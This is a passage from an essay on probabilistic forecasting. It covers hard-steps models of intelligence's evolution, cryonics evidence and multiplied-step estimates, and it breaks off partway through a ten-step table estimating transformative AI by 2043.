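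An event that seems to have happened only once is not necessarily improbable, because the evidence of other cases may have disappeared. For example, biologists long thought that the ancestors of plants were the only complex cells to turn a captured bacterium into a permanent part that performs photosynthesis. Then they found an amoeba that had apparently done much the same within the last 140 million years. Only three such species are known. If they had lived a billion years ago and died out, palaeontologists would almost certainly not have recognised a second case.

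An event may also happen only once because the first success prevents later ones. The first organisms to succeed may take all the available food and space, or change the planet so that others cannot follow. For instance, life began in an atmosphere with almost no oxygen, and later organisms released enough oxygen to destroy those conditions.

Mills and colleagues then offer another explanation for our late arrival. Complex cells and animals may have been unable to evolve until the oceans and atmosphere suited them, which took billions of years. Once conditions were right, each step may have been fairly likely. They present this as a testable alternative to the hard-steps model, not a refutation of it.

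Watson (2025), in *The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, defends the model but accepts that the environment caused long delays. Without delays, *n* hard steps should on average end after *n*/(*n* + 1) of the habitable period, so finishing at 80% suggests four steps. Watson added periods in which the next step could not happen:

average time of the last step = (*n* × habitable period + total delay) / (*n* + 1)

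If the habitable period lasts 5.7 billion years and the delays total 1.5 billion, two steps should be complete after 4.3 billion years and three after 4.65 billion. The actual time lies between these figures. Watson's preferred candidates for these steps are oxygen-releasing photosynthesis, complex cells and the combination of traits that separates humans from other animals. He includes humans because he sees no fundamental reason a technological species could not have appeared at any time in the last 500 million years.

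Mills and colleagues doubt that last candidate, because tool use, communication and learning from others all occur in other species and seem to differ from ours mostly in degree. They add that geologists might struggle to find traces of an industrial civilisation that existed hundreds of millions of years ago, so we can't be certain that ours was the first.

Astronomers may be able to test part of this. Finding both oxygen and methane in the atmosphere of a distant planet would be a strong sign of photosynthesis there and would count against Watson's view. But AI engineers don't have to reinvent photosynthesis. The step from clever animals to humans matters much more for AI, and astronomers can't detect that step from a planet's atmosphere.

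### The cost of rerunning evolution

If intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve, engineers could in principle produce it by running evolution on a computer. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that this would take 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations a second, the range mentioned earlier as an example of a loose bound.

They started with the world's roughly 10¹⁹ insects and assumed that each has 10⁵ neurons, as many as a fruit fly, for a total of 10²⁴. This is generous, since most small insects may have only a few thousand neurons. They multiplied by ten to include all other animals, which gives 10²⁵ neurons alive at once. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the computer would have to run a billion times faster than life, equivalent to simulating 10³⁴ neurons at normal speed.

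The computation needed to simulate each neuron depends on how detailed the model is. A very simple model needs about 1,000 operations a second, and a realistic electrical model needs 1.2 million. The most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more than that, which gives the upper figure of 10⁴⁴. The lower figure is based on models that treat groups of neurons together and need 100 to 1,000 times fewer operations than the simple one. That is still at least one operation per neuron per second, so these inputs seem to give 10³⁴, not the published 10³¹.

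Shulman and Bostrom assumed that affordable computers become ten times as powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, computers would take about 120 years to get from 10¹⁶ operations a second, the speed of the best supercomputer at the time, to 10³⁴, and nearly 190 years to get to 10⁴⁴.

Much of this work would be unnecessary, because much of natural selection acted on traits such as resistance to parasites, mutations that had always been fatal kept recurring, and selection often favoured animals that matured quickly over clever ones. But the possible reduction given earlier runs from 5 to 25 orders of magnitude, which makes the estimate too uncertain to support a forecast. Lowering the corrected range by 5 orders of magnitude gives 10²⁹ to 10³⁹ operations a second, far beyond any computer. Lowering it by 25 gives 10⁹ to 10¹⁹, which runs from less than a phone can do to several times what the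 fastest supercomputer can.

The calculation also leaves out the animals' bodies and surroundings. Simple virtual worlds might be good enough, and even better for selecting intelligence, but a perfect physical simulation would take far too much computing power. Using real robots instead could take millions of years, because they would have to live in real time. And if evolution on Earth was lucky, the computer might have to simulate a vast number of planets before intelligence evolved once. Shulman and Bostrom doubted that the argument from evolutionary algorithms could be made to work.

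### How much of the argument survives

They were more positive about the argument from problem difficulty, concluding that selection effects weaken it but don't defeat it. The argument has strong support under the self-indication assumption. The evolutionary record gives it perhaps moderate support under the self-sampling assumption, because the existence of clever animals and the limited number of hard steps rule out many ways for intelligence to be extremely hard to evolve. Our late arrival, however, suggests that it isn't very easy to evolve.

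To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose someone's credence that human-level AI is feasible is 0.9 on the common hypothesis above and 0.6 on the rare one. The second figure is well above zero because engineers may find routes that evolution could not take. With the self-indication assumption, the overall credence is almost exactly 0.9. With self-sampling and ten billion planets, it is 0.75, halfway between the two figures. If the animal evidence is three times as likely on the common hypothesis, the credence in that hypothesis rises to 0.75 and the credence in feasibility to about 0.83. The selection effect therefore lowers this person's credence in feasibility by 7 to 15 percentage points. The reduction would be larger if they thought that engineers could hardly ever solve a problem that was hard for evolution.

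Because of the selection effect, Chalmers gave the evolutionary argument a secondary role. He preferred to rely on the possibility of emulating a brain, which means simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Whether a computer could do that is a separate question, and the selection effect doesn't affect the answer, because there are now about eight billion human brains to study, however unlikely it was that the first would evolve.

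## Weighing partial demonstrations: the evidence on cryonics

Cryonics, like brain emulation, relies on the idea that a brain's physical structure holds a person's memories and character. Nobody has revived a person from cryonic storage. But researchers have revived worms that had learned a smell before being frozen, transplanted rat kidneys after months in cold storage, and recorded signals in mouse brain tissue that had been at −196°C. Each is a partial demonstration, meaning that it achieves part of what the full technology would have to do.

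By Bayes' rule, a partial demonstration should raise the estimated probability that the full technology is feasible only to the extent that the demonstration was more likely if the technology is feasible than if it is not. People easily misjudge how likely the demonstration would be if the technology were infeasible, because a technology can be infeasible for several reasons and a demonstration may rule out only one of them.

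Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that people will ever be able to revive a patient preserved today. They put 20% on brain tissue being unable to survive *vitrification*, in which protective chemicals replace much of the tissue's water and fast cooling turns the liquid into glass instead of ice. They put the other 75% on different obstacles, such as damage that happens before the brain is cold. These figures are invented. A laboratory then announces that brain tissue has functioned again after being vitrified.

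| Hypothesis | Credence before | Chance of such an announcement | Credence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revival is feasible | 5% | 50% | 6.1% |
| Brain tissue can't survive vitrification | 20% | 5% | 2.4% |
| Something else makes revival infeasible | 75% | 50% | 91.5% |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the two figures before it, divided by the sum of the three products, 0.41. The 5% chance in the second row allows for a mistaken result. The announcement almost removes the worry about fragile tissue, but it raises the credence in revival by only about one percentage point. Someone who also started with a 5% credence in revival, but whose only doubt was about fragile tissue, would go up to 34%.

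### How often demonstrations lead to use

Engineers often describe a technology's progress using *technology readiness levels*, a scale from 1 to 9 that began at NASA in the 1970s. At level 1, scientists have observed the basic principle, and at level 3 they have a proof of concept. At level 4, the parts work together in a laboratory, and at level 5 they work together in fairly realistic conditions. At level 9, the technology has worked in actual use. The University of Minnesota, which is offering licences for the method used on the rat kidneys, puts it at level 4 to 5.

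That rating applies to storing kidneys. Cryonics as a whole can't be readier than its least ready part, and nobody has repaired a preserved brain even in a laboratory. The scale also doesn't measure the chance that a technology at level 4 will ever reach level 9. Estimating that chance requires a base rate.

Medicine has some of the best records of what follows a partial demonstration. Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues (2024), in *Analysis of animal-to-human translation shows that only 5% of animal-tested therapeutic interventions*, used 122 reviews covering 367 treatments for 54 diseases. Of the 281 treatments first tested in animals more than ten years earlier, half had reached a study in humans, 40% a randomised trial, and 5% regulatory approval. The approval rate was 1% for diseases of the heart and circulation and 20% for cancer, though the cancer figure is based on only 15 treatments.

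*The 5% Problem*, an article about how researchers responded to this result, says that 5% of treatments that succeed in animals go on to win approval. The figure is actually 5% of all treatments tested on animals. About four in five animal studies of the most-studied treatments had positive results, so the approval rate for treatments that succeed in animals is probably slightly higher, perhaps 6%. But Ineichen and colleagues warn that reviewers may prefer fields where some treatments have already reached patients, in which case the true rate would be lower.

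*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* followed 1,257 studies of acute injuries in rodents, 20% of which led to human trials. Among the 83 drugs that reached trials, regulators approved three new drugs for the use tested in rodents, four more with caveats, and another 29 for a different use. A promising demonstration can therefore be decent evidence that a technique will be useful for something, but much weaker evidence for the use people first had in mind.

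These rates fit the step from rat kidneys to human kidneys better than cryonics. A human drug trial repeats much of what researchers did in animals, whereas cryonics has to go from preserving healthy animal tissue to preserving a whole human brain after death, and then requires a repair that nobody has attempted. The comparison is too harsh on cryonics in one respect, because the drugs had to succeed within a few decades and a preserved person could wait for centuries. But waiting helps only if the preservation kept what matters, so the 5% still seems too high for cryonics.

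### Animals that survive freezing

For a cryonics patient to live again, enough of the brain's structure must survive until preservation. Preservation must not destroy that structure, storage must keep it unchanged, and somebody must eventually repair the brain or rebuild what was in it.

Storage is the least doubtful of these. Clinics keep human embryos in liquid nitrogen for years, and some grow into healthy children. The neurologist Alexander German explains in *We're closer than ever to bringing back life from cryogenic freezing* (BBC Science Focus) that molecules in vitrified tissue hardly move, so chemical decay almost stops. He thinks radiation may be a bigger problem over long periods.

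Unlike faster-than-light travel, cryonics has partial examples in nature. In winter, up to about two-thirds of the water in a wood frog's body turns to ice and its heart stops. The frog's liver releases large amounts of glucose, which helps keep ice from forming inside the cells, and in spring the frog thaws and recovers. This shows that an animal with a backbone and a brain can revive after its heart stops and much of its body freezes. But most wood frogs survive only a few degrees below freezing, and even the hardiest, in Alaska, survive only to about −18°C. At those temperatures some of the water stays liquid and chemical reactions continue slowly, so the frog can't stay frozen for decades.

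The Siberian salamander may be a closer match. *Extremely deep-frozen region of brain can process electrical learning stimuli again*, a press release from the German university FAU, mentions reports that the salamander survives at −50°C and spends decades in permafrost, protected by glycerol from its liver. If those reports are right, a fairly complex brain can survive decades of cold. But −50°C is much warmer than the roughly −130°C at which treated brain tissue turns to glass.

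Tardigrades, animals less than a millimetre long, have survived cooling to within a degree of absolute zero. They survive best when dried out and curled up, with almost no water left to freeze. Researchers have also revived some from Antarctic moss kept in a freezer for 30 years. So extreme cold doesn't always kill an animal with a nervous system. But a tardigrade's brain has only a few hundred cells, and drying out a human brain would wreck it.

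The longest claimed suspension is that of some nematodes, tiny roundworms that Russian researchers thawed from Siberian permafrost. Later dating of plant material buried with the worms put their age at about 46,000 years, but some scientists suspect that younger worms had got into the samples. Laboratory work makes long survival more believable. *Dehydrated Caenorhabditis elegans Stocks Are Resistant to Multiple Freeze-Thaw Cycles* found that dried worms of another species survive repeated freezing and live longer in colder storage. If the Siberian date is right, a simple animal can stay suspended far longer than a cryonics patient would probably need.

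All these animals were alive when they froze, had evolved ways of protecting themselves, and revived without help. A cryonics patient has usually just died from an illness or old age, and has no evolved protection against freezing. The animals are therefore good evidence that suspended life is possible, some evidence about preservation and storage, and almost no evidence that anyone could repair a brain that froze after death.

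### Worms that remembered a smell

The best-known experiment on memory after freezing used *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a nematode about a millimetre long. In *Persistence of Long-Term Memory in Vitrified and Revived Caenorhabditis elegans* (2015), researchers exposed newly hatched worms to benzaldehyde, which smells of almonds. Worms that encounter a smell at this age respond to it differently as adults. The researchers vitrified the worms at the next stage of growth, revived them, and tested how they moved towards the smell once they were adults. The worms still showed the effect of the early exposure, as did worms that the researchers had frozen slowly.

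This result bears on whether preservation can keep a memory. It is the only one discussed here in which an animal learned something, was preserved in the cold, and still showed what it had learned after revival. Radomski and Vita-More (2026), in *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*, point out that nobody has independently replicated the experiment, which Natasha Vita-More helped conduct. They add that the worm has about 300 neurons, compared with roughly 86 billion in a human brain, so the result shows only what is possible in a simple system.

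*Use of fine capillaries for cryopreservation of Caenorhabditis elegans by vitrification* (Barranco, Cabo-Ruiz and Risco, 2023) describes a better way to vitrify the worms. It is not a replication either, because of that focus and because it shares an author with the 2015 study. It mentions that only about 35% of worms usually survive slow freezing. Researchers can test memory only in the survivors, which may have suffered less damage than the rest.

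### Rat kidneys

In 2023 a team at the University of Minnesota reported that it had vitrified rat kidneys, stored them for up to 100 days, rewarmed them and transplanted them. The surgeons had removed both of each rat's own kidneys, so the rats would have died if the stored ones had not worked. In *Cryopreservation breaks the organ transplant time barrier*, de Haan and Rabelink (2023) called the result ground-breaking for organ banking.

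Warming was the hard part, because an organ that warms unevenly can crack, and ice can form in any part that warms too slowly. The team filled the kidneys' blood vessels with magnetic nanoparticles and applied a rapidly alternating magnetic field, which heated the particles and warmed every part of each kidney at about the same rate.

The experiment showed that people can preserve and rewarm an entire mammalian organ well enough to keep an animal alive. It is decent evidence that people could bank human kidneys, although those are more than a hundred times as heavy. It is weaker evidence for cryonics. A kidney works if enough of its filters work, no matter which ones, but a brain could have plenty of healthy cells and still have lost the connections that made it a particular person's. The kidneys also came from healthy rats, and the surgeons could prepare them without delay.

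### The mouse hippocampus

*Cryopreservation of rat hippocampal slices by vitrification* reported in 2006 that slices of the hippocampus, a part of the brain that helps form memories, kept their structure and stayed alive after vitrification. Another twenty years passed before anyone showed that such slices could also recover most of their normal electrical behaviour.

In *Functional recovery of the adult murine hippocampus after cryopreservation by vitrification*, German, Akdaş and colleagues (2026) cut mouse hippocampus into slices about a third of a millimetre thick. They soaked the slices in increasingly strong mixtures of protective chemicals, up to 59%, then cooled them on a copper cylinder at −196°C. Ten minutes to seven days later, they rewarmed the slices at about 80°C a second and washed the chemicals out in stages.

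The neurons began signalling to one another again. The team could still produce *long-term potentiation*, a lasting increase in the strength of a connection after repeated stimulation, which most neuroscientists consider important for learning. About an hour after the stimulation, the response in one pathway was 138% of its starting level, compared with 158% in fresh slices. With seven or eight slices in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

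Recovery was incomplete. Some neurons had become harder to excite, and the tissue used about a quarter less oxygen than fresh tissue. Slices given the chemicals but not deeply cooled lost about as much, so the chemicals probably did most of this damage.

Whole brains were much harder to preserve. Chemicals can soak into a slice from its surfaces, but they have to enter an intact brain through its blood vessels, and water crosses the vessel walls more easily than they do. In the first attempts, the brains lost more than half their weight and never responded again. The team then alternated the full-strength mixture with a weaker solution that put water back, which limited the weight loss to about 30%. They stored these brains inside the skull at −140°C for one to eight days.

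About one attempt in three gave usable tissue. German and colleagues left the failed attempts out of their measurements, and they acknowledge that the results may therefore show the best case. They also had to cut the rewarmed brain into slices to test it, so the experiment did not show a whole brain working again.

The team could also observe the tissue only briefly, since brain slices deteriorate within 10 to 15 hours anyway. Long-term potentiation after rewarming shows that the tissue could still change in the way that learning seems to require, and the microscope images suggest that existing connections survived. But the team did not try to recover anything a mouse had learned, so they did not test whether old memories survived.

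Size is another obstacle. A human brain weighs about 3,000 times as much as a mouse's, which makes it roughly 14 times as wide. The time heat takes to spread through an object grows with the square of its width, so a human brain would take about 200 times as long to cool from the outside, giving ice more time to form. Slices in a stronger, 65% mixture formed no visible ice even when the team warmed them slowly, but that concentration cut the tissue's oxygen use to less than half of normal. Magnetic nanoparticles might help warm a large brain faster, but they can't speed up the cooling.

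German told BBC Science Focus that the study establishes a principle about nerve tissue but does not show that anyone could preserve and revive a whole animal. He also said that it removes the objection that adult brain tissue is too fragile for such treatment, which is largely true for small pieces of mouse brain. Like the announcement in the example above, the study should therefore have a large effect only on people whose main doubt was about fragile tissue. German and colleagues see limited implications for cryonics because they did not reproduce the changes that happen in a brain around the time of death.

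The method may become useful sooner for drug research. Surgeons sometimes remove brain tissue from people with epilepsy, and researchers currently have to study it immediately. German's company, Hiber, wants to supply preserved human brain tissue for this purpose, which would work even if nobody ever revives a whole brain.

### What neuroscientists think a preserved brain contains

Supporters of cryonics often say that a preserved brain only has to contain enough information for people with better technology to work out its original arrangement, much as someone can piece together a shredded letter, even if the brain doesn't work again when warmed. On this view, the failed mouse brains may still have contained that information, and the important question is where the brain stores memories.

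Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, put that question to 312 neuroscientists. About 71% agreed that long-term memories depend mainly on which neurons connect and how strongly, but they disagreed about how much fine detail one would need to record. The survey also described a method that fixes the brain's proteins in place with chemicals and then vitrifies the brain. Respondents gave a median probability of 41% that a brain successfully preserved this way would keep enough information to decode, in theory, at least some long-term memories.

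The answers clustered around 10% and 75%, so most were not close to the 41% median. Someone with no idea which group is right could reasonably choose a number near 40%, but they should expect it to change a lot once neuroscientists understand memory better.

The question was also quite favourable to preservation, because respondents were to assume a perfect procedure and consider only "some" memories. But the median hardly changed, at 40%, when they estimated the chance of using such a brain to build an emulation that would reproduce the original's long-term memory behaviour. It rose to 62% if scientists had also recorded the living brain's activity beforehand, which no cryonics company does in the detail assumed here.

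The response rate was 12.1% among researchers who had published on the physical basis of memory and 7.3% among people from a series of neuroscience conferences. The invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, so an interest in cryonics probably drew few respondents. The median answer was 30% among the memory researchers and 50% in the conference group, but only 33 memory researchers responded, so the difference could be due to chance.

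The three authors also have ties to brain preservation. Kendziorra works with the European Biostasis Foundation, a Swiss cryonics organisation, and Zeleznikow-Johnston wrote a book whose subtitle calls for abolishing death. All three co-wrote the review *Structural brain preservation* (McKenzie, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 2024), in which they argue that current methods have a "non-negligible chance" of allowing people to live again.

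These ties and the low response rates make the exact median less reliable. If supporters of preservation were more likely to respond, the higher cluster would be too large and the median too high. But this bias probably wouldn't create the two clusters, so the finding that neuroscientists disagree sharply is probably more reliable than the 41% median.

### Damage before preservation and repair afterwards

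None of the laboratory results came from a brain that had gone long without blood, as a cryonics patient's often has. McKenzie and colleagues explain that after the heart stops, some of the brain's small blood vessels may stay blocked even if a medical team restores blood flow. Protective chemicals then can't reach every part of the brain, and ice may form in the parts they miss. McKenzie and colleagues also say that nobody has published a procedure that reliably keeps all of a human brain's connections traceable.

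Radomski and Vita-More cite some early evidence from human brains. In a preprint, researchers from 21st Century Medicine, a company that develops vitrification methods, and Alcor, an American cryonics organisation, reported that vitrified human brains kept their fine structure. They also reported that the brains shrank and that some tissue was damaged when the chemicals did not wash out completely. Other scientists had not yet reviewed the work.

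McKenzie and colleagues argue that damage visible under a microscope doesn't always mean lost information. The amounts of many molecules in the brain rise and fall together, so one could estimate the amount of a missing molecule from those that survive. Similarly, the remains of a broken membrane may lie close to where the membrane was. This is plausible for light damage but harder to assess for heavy damage, because a supporter can always say that future instruments will recover what current ones can't.

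Researchers could test the argument by imaging an animal's brain tissue, damaging it the way death does, and asking a second team to reconstruct the original from what was left. McKenzie and colleagues want such methods tested soon. A successful reconstruction would be better evidence for cryonics than another revived slice, because it would address damage that the existing experiments avoided.

There are only proposals for the repair itself. One is to mend the brain from within using molecular machines, which would require much of the molecular manufacturing that nobody has yet achieved. Chemically fixing the brain's proteins before storage would make this harder, because reversing the resulting bonds is far beyond current technology. The other proposal is to scan the brain and emulate it. The median neuroscientist in the survey gave an even chance that someone will have emulated a human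 brain by about 2125. On that estimate, a person preserved now would have to stay in storage for about a century, which vitrified tissue could probably withstand if somebody kept refilling the liquid nitrogen.

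## Splitting an estimate into steps and multiplying them

The earlier estimate of whether a technology will exist by 2100 was the product of four conditional probabilities. This is one case of a general method in which forecasters list the steps that must all succeed, estimate the probability of each assuming the earlier ones have succeeded, and multiply the results. For cryonics, the main steps are preservation, storage and repair.

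The product is very sensitive to the probability assigned to each step. Six steps at 50% each give 1.6%, six at 80% give 26%, and six at 95% give 74%.

It also matters a great deal whether each estimate really assumes that the earlier steps succeeded. The computer scientist and cryonics advocate Ralph Merkle gives an example in *Will Cryonics Work?*. Someone might require that civilisation survive, that the cryonics company survive, and that there be money for a revival. Suppose the chances of these, each taken alone, are 50%, 40% and 36%. Multiplying them gives 7%. But the company can survive only if civilisation does, so its chance rises to 80% once we assume that civilisation has survived. If only a surviving company could pay, the chance of having the money rises to 90% once we assume that the company is still there. The correct product is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.9, or 36%, five times the first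 answer. (These numbers are invented.)

### Estimates for cryonics

In *Will Cryonics Work?*, the physician Harris (1989) multiplied the probabilities of 13 steps, using an equation adapted from one by the chemical engineer Dale Warren. Harris counted a revival as successful if the revived person had at least half of the original's memories and felt like the same person. He gave each step an optimistic and a pessimistic probability, which multiplied to 15% and 0.2%. In an appendix to the article, the computer scientist Mike Perry went through the same steps and got 13% to 77%.

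| Step | Harris | Perry |
|---|---|---|
| Identity is physical | 95–99% | Almost 100% |
| Identity lies in the brain's structure | 95–99% | Almost 100% |
| Preservation starts soon enough | 75–95% | 75–95% |
| Preservation keeps enough information | 50–90% | 50–95% |
| No accident thaws the brain | 95–99% | 90–99% |
| Molecular nanotechnology is physically possible | 90–98% | Almost 100% |
| *Product of the six technical steps* | 29–81% | 34–89% |
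| The cryonics company survives | 20–60% | Not estimated separately |
| Society stays stable | 70–90% | Not estimated separately |
| Cryonics stays legal | 70–90% | Not estimated separately |
| People develop the nanotechnology | 95–99% | Not estimated separately |
| Nanotechnology causes no catastrophe | 20–50% | Not estimated separately |
| Revival is cheap enough | 85–95% | Not estimated separately |
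| Society permits revival | 50–80% | Not estimated separately |
| *All seven social steps* | 0.8–18% | 39–86% |
| Overall | 0.2–15% | 13–77% |

Harris and Perry almost agree about the technology, but their pessimistic figures for the social steps differ by a factor of nearly 50. Perry argued that the social steps depend on one another, because wide acceptance of cryonics would make companies safer, laws more favorable and revival easier to pay for.

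He therefore replaced the seven social steps with a short scenario. He gave a patient a 75% to 95% chance of staying in storage for the next 20 years, and researchers a 60% to 90% chance of learning to vitrify and revive brains in that time. If they did, he thought the social side had an 85% to 95% chance of working out afterwards, and if they didn't, only 1% to 50%. His optimistic figure is:

0.95 × (0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.86

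Perry was right that the social steps are linked, but his answer depends heavily on one forecast, which failed. Nobody had revived a vitrified brain by 2009, and nobody has since. By his formula, a patient who got through those 20 years without the breakthrough has only the 1% to 50% chance of getting through the social steps. Multiplying that by his technical figures gives an overall chance of about 0.3% to 45%.

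Harris thought nanotechnology was possible partly because living organisms copy themselves, which shows that self-copying machines can exist. He was less sure how small computers could get, partly because there is no example in nature. An example in nature can raise the product only through the steps it bears on, so even if organisms had removed all his doubt about the nanotechnology step, his pessimistic total would have risen only from 0.23% to 0.25%.

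Other people have used the same method and reached results very different from Merkle's figure of 85% or higher. *Plastination versus Cryonics*, an essay comparing ways to preserve brains, lists several of these estimates, including one of about 6% by the economist Robin Hanson in 2009. In *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* (2011), the programmer Jeff Kaufman listed 31 things that could go wrong and put the odds of success at 1 in 567, or about 0.2%.

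Hanson made a new estimate with eight steps in *Cryonics Chances* (2024). He gave six of them at least 80%. He put the chance that preservation saves enough information at 50%, a little above the median answer of about 40% when neuroscientists were surveyed on a similar question. His lowest figure was 15%, for the chance that companies would keep a patient frozen until revival. The product of all eight was 4%. He thought this would rise to 18% if companies fixed brains chemically so they could be stored near room temperature, because the brains would no longer depend on anyone to refill the nitrogen.

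| Estimate | Chance of success | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| Harris, 1989 | 0.2–15% | Someone preserved with the methods of 1989, including the risk of a long delay after death |
| Perry, 1989 | 13–77% | The same |
| Hanson, 2009 | About 6% | Useful revival, after ten conditional steps |
| Kaufman, 2011 | About 0.2% | An American who signs up, including the risk of never being frozen |
| Merkle, undated | 85% or more | A well-preserved patient, if there is no dystopia and people develop mature nanotechnology and use it for revival |
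| Hanson, 2024 | 4%, or 18% with fixation | Revival to a life that the customer would pay for now |

Most of the gap between Merkle's estimate and Harris's comes from what Merkle assumes. If we set the steps Merkle assumes to 100% in Harris's list (the quality of the preservation, social upheaval, the law, and the development and use of nanotechnology), Harris's figures for the four remaining steps multiply to between 17% and 58%. Nearly all the remaining doubt is about whether the cryonics company will last. Without that step, the range is 86% to 97%, which is about what Merkle says. So the two disagree mainly about the company, which Merkle thinks is very likely to last unless there is a wider catastrophe.

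The estimate also depends on whose revival the question covers. *What is the probability of cryonics working?*, an essay by a long-standing cryonics member, reports the results of two questions on the forecasting site Metaculus. In one, 436 forecasters collectively gave a person frozen today a 5.8% chance of waking with nearly all their memories. In the other, 56 forecasters gave a 58% chance that somebody preserved for over a year would be revived or emulated before 2200. Both can be right, because the second requires only one success among many patients.

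People who answer the same questions can still reach very different estimates. For *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Kaufman took five other people through a list of 24 possible failures, and the six final estimates of the chance that cryonics would work ranged from about 1 in 2 to 1 in 1,500. Going through the list showed that they disagreed most about whether current methods are unable to preserve everything that matters. One person put the probability of that failure at 0%, another put it at 35%, and Kaufman put it at 95% after reading a neuroscientist's objections. If he had used 35%, his estimate would have been 13 times higher, or about 1 in 115.

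### The multiple stage fallacy

In August 2015, the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. He listed six stages Trump would have to get through and gave him at best an even chance at each. Trump won the nomination the next year. Business Insider's *NATE SILVER* quotes Silver as later admitting that "we basically got the Republican race wrong".

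One such miss doesn't discredit a method, because events with a 2% chance sometimes happen. But Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk and human reasoning, argued that the method was at fault and called the error the *multiple stage fallacy*. Kaufman quotes his argument at length in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

Yudkowsky's main complaint was that Silver had probably not made his later estimates conditional on the earlier stages. Someone who sees a candidate win four stages against expectations should conclude that the candidate is stronger than they thought and therefore more likely to win the last two.

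A simple model shows how large this effect can be. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a candidate is strong, with a 90% chance at each stage, and a 90% chance that the candidate is weak, with a 40% chance at each. Before the race, the chance of passing any particular stage is 45%, and six stages at 45% give 0.8%. The correct figure is:

0.1 × 0.9⁶ + 0.9 × 0.4⁶ = 0.057

That is 5.7%, about seven times higher. Four wins raise the probability that the candidate is strong from 10% to 74%, and the chance of winning the last two stages is then 64%. Using 45% for each of those stages would give 20%. Yudkowsky added that even people who know this tend to revise their estimates too little when they only imagine the early wins.

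He also thought people avoid probabilities close to 0 or 1. If somebody never gives a step more than 90%, their estimate for 20 steps together can't be more than about 12%, even if each step is nearly certain. A sceptic can therefore make almost anything look unlikely by listing more steps.

The other problem is that a listed step may not be necessary. Harris counted cryonics staying legal as a required step and gave it a 70% chance in his pessimistic case. But if cryonics were banned, a company might move its patients abroad, as the Metaculus essay points out, and Perry thought ten thousand committed people might be able to look after them in secret for some years. If such measures worked half the time, the chance of passing this step would be 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5, or 85%.

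Yudkowsky had called Kaufman's cryonics post an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious" example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied that he had made each estimate conditional on the earlier ones and had said so in a footnote. He gave only a 5% chance that running him as a simulation would be too expensive, for example, because a society that had got that far would have very cheap computers. He saw no important alternative routes to revival, and put physical revival without scanning at under 0.1%. He also denied setting out to make cryonics look bad; he had decided beforehand to sign up if the chance came out above 1 in 33.

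Kaufman conceded that his first list had too many "other" entries. Together, the four gave a 75% chance of failure, and without them his estimate would have been about 1 in 147 instead of 1 in 567.

He defended the general method by pointing out that businesses use it routinely. A company estimates what share of visitors will click on an advertisement, what share of those will register, and what share of those will pay. Multiplying these shares predicts sales fairly well. The example is a good defence of the arithmetic but a weaker defence of using it for cryonics, because a website can count thousands of visitors at each step, while there are no data on how often societies choose to revive frozen people.

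The multiplication rule is a theorem of probability, so if every step is necessary and the product is too low, at least one of the conditional estimates is too low. The name "multiple stage fallacy" is therefore slightly misleading, because the error is in the estimates, not the use of stages. In the cryonics case, Kaufman seems to have answered the charge that he forgot to condition each estimate on the earlier steps succeeding. It is harder to know whether he conditioned enough, probably even for him.

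One commenter on Kaufman's 2011 post suggested a useful check. If we can predict that breaking a step into smaller ones will lower the estimate, something has gone wrong, because we should already have allowed for what we expect to find. Careful splitting should sometimes raise an estimate, for example when a feared problem turns out to require several unlikely failures at once.

### How the list itself changes the answer

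In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein tested how splitting a problem into parts affects people's judgement. They showed people *fault trees*, diagrams that break a failure down into possible causes, and asked them to estimate what share of a car's failures to start was due to each cause. One group saw six kinds of cause, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus a category for everything else, where they put about 8% of failures. Another group saw a tree without three of the six. The first group had given those three 39% in total, so the second group should have put about 47% under "everything else", but they put 14% there. Experienced mechanics made the same sort of mistake.

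The researchers also found that people gave a cause more weight when the tree showed it as two branches instead of one. Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler reported a similar result in 1994. One group of subjects put the chance that a random death was from natural causes at 58%. Another group judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and those estimates added up to 73%.

These experiments suggest that a list of 31 ways for cryonics to fail will make failure seem more likely than a list of five, but they don't show that the longer list is less accurate. People who saw the shorter fault tree neglected real causes, and someone who judges cryonics as a whole may do the same. The Metaculus essay cites research that found people usually overestimate the chance that a series of necessary steps will all succeed. So splitting an estimate may correct one bias while introducing another,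 and it is hard to tell in advance which will be larger.

Hanson polled his social media followers on the conditional chance of each of his eight steps and, separately, on the total chance of success. The product of the median step estimates was about 60 times smaller than the median total. His respondents were self-selected and the fitted medians were rough (one came out above 100%), but a factor of 60 is too large to ignore. Some of the step estimates could also be checked. For each of the first two steps, dying where a company could reach them and being frozen competently, people gave a median failure rate of about 69%. Hanson says the real failure rates are far lower. Where records exist, it seems better to use them than intuition.

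Someone who wants a high answer can use the opposite trick and list alternative routes to success. A commenter on Kaufman's 2012 post worked out both cases. If people never give a necessary step more than 99%, the estimate for a hundred such steps is 37% or less. It is at least 63% for a hundred independent alternative routes if people never give any of them less than 1%. An enthusiast could list ways to recover the information in a damaged brain, such as reading it directly, inferring it from nearby structures, or filling gaps from the person's letters. But these routes are likely to fail together, since an hour without blood flow might ruin several of them.

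A forecaster can protect against both errors by estimating the overall probability in three ways: directly, by splitting it into steps that must all succeed, and by splitting it into alternative routes that might work. If the three answers are close, the choice of list has little effect on the estimate. If they differ by a factor of 60, the forecaster should find out which inputs cause the gap before trusting any of them.

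### Ten steps to transformative AI

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders applied the method to AI in a 2023 paper for an Open Philanthropy contest. They asked whether "transformative" AI, meaning roughly AI that can do nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, would exist by 2043. They estimated the probability of each of ten steps, conditional on the ones before it.

| Step by 2043 | Probability |
|---|---|
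| People invent the necessary algorithms | 60% |
| People find a way for the AI to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the work of one person | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and make them in large numbers | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
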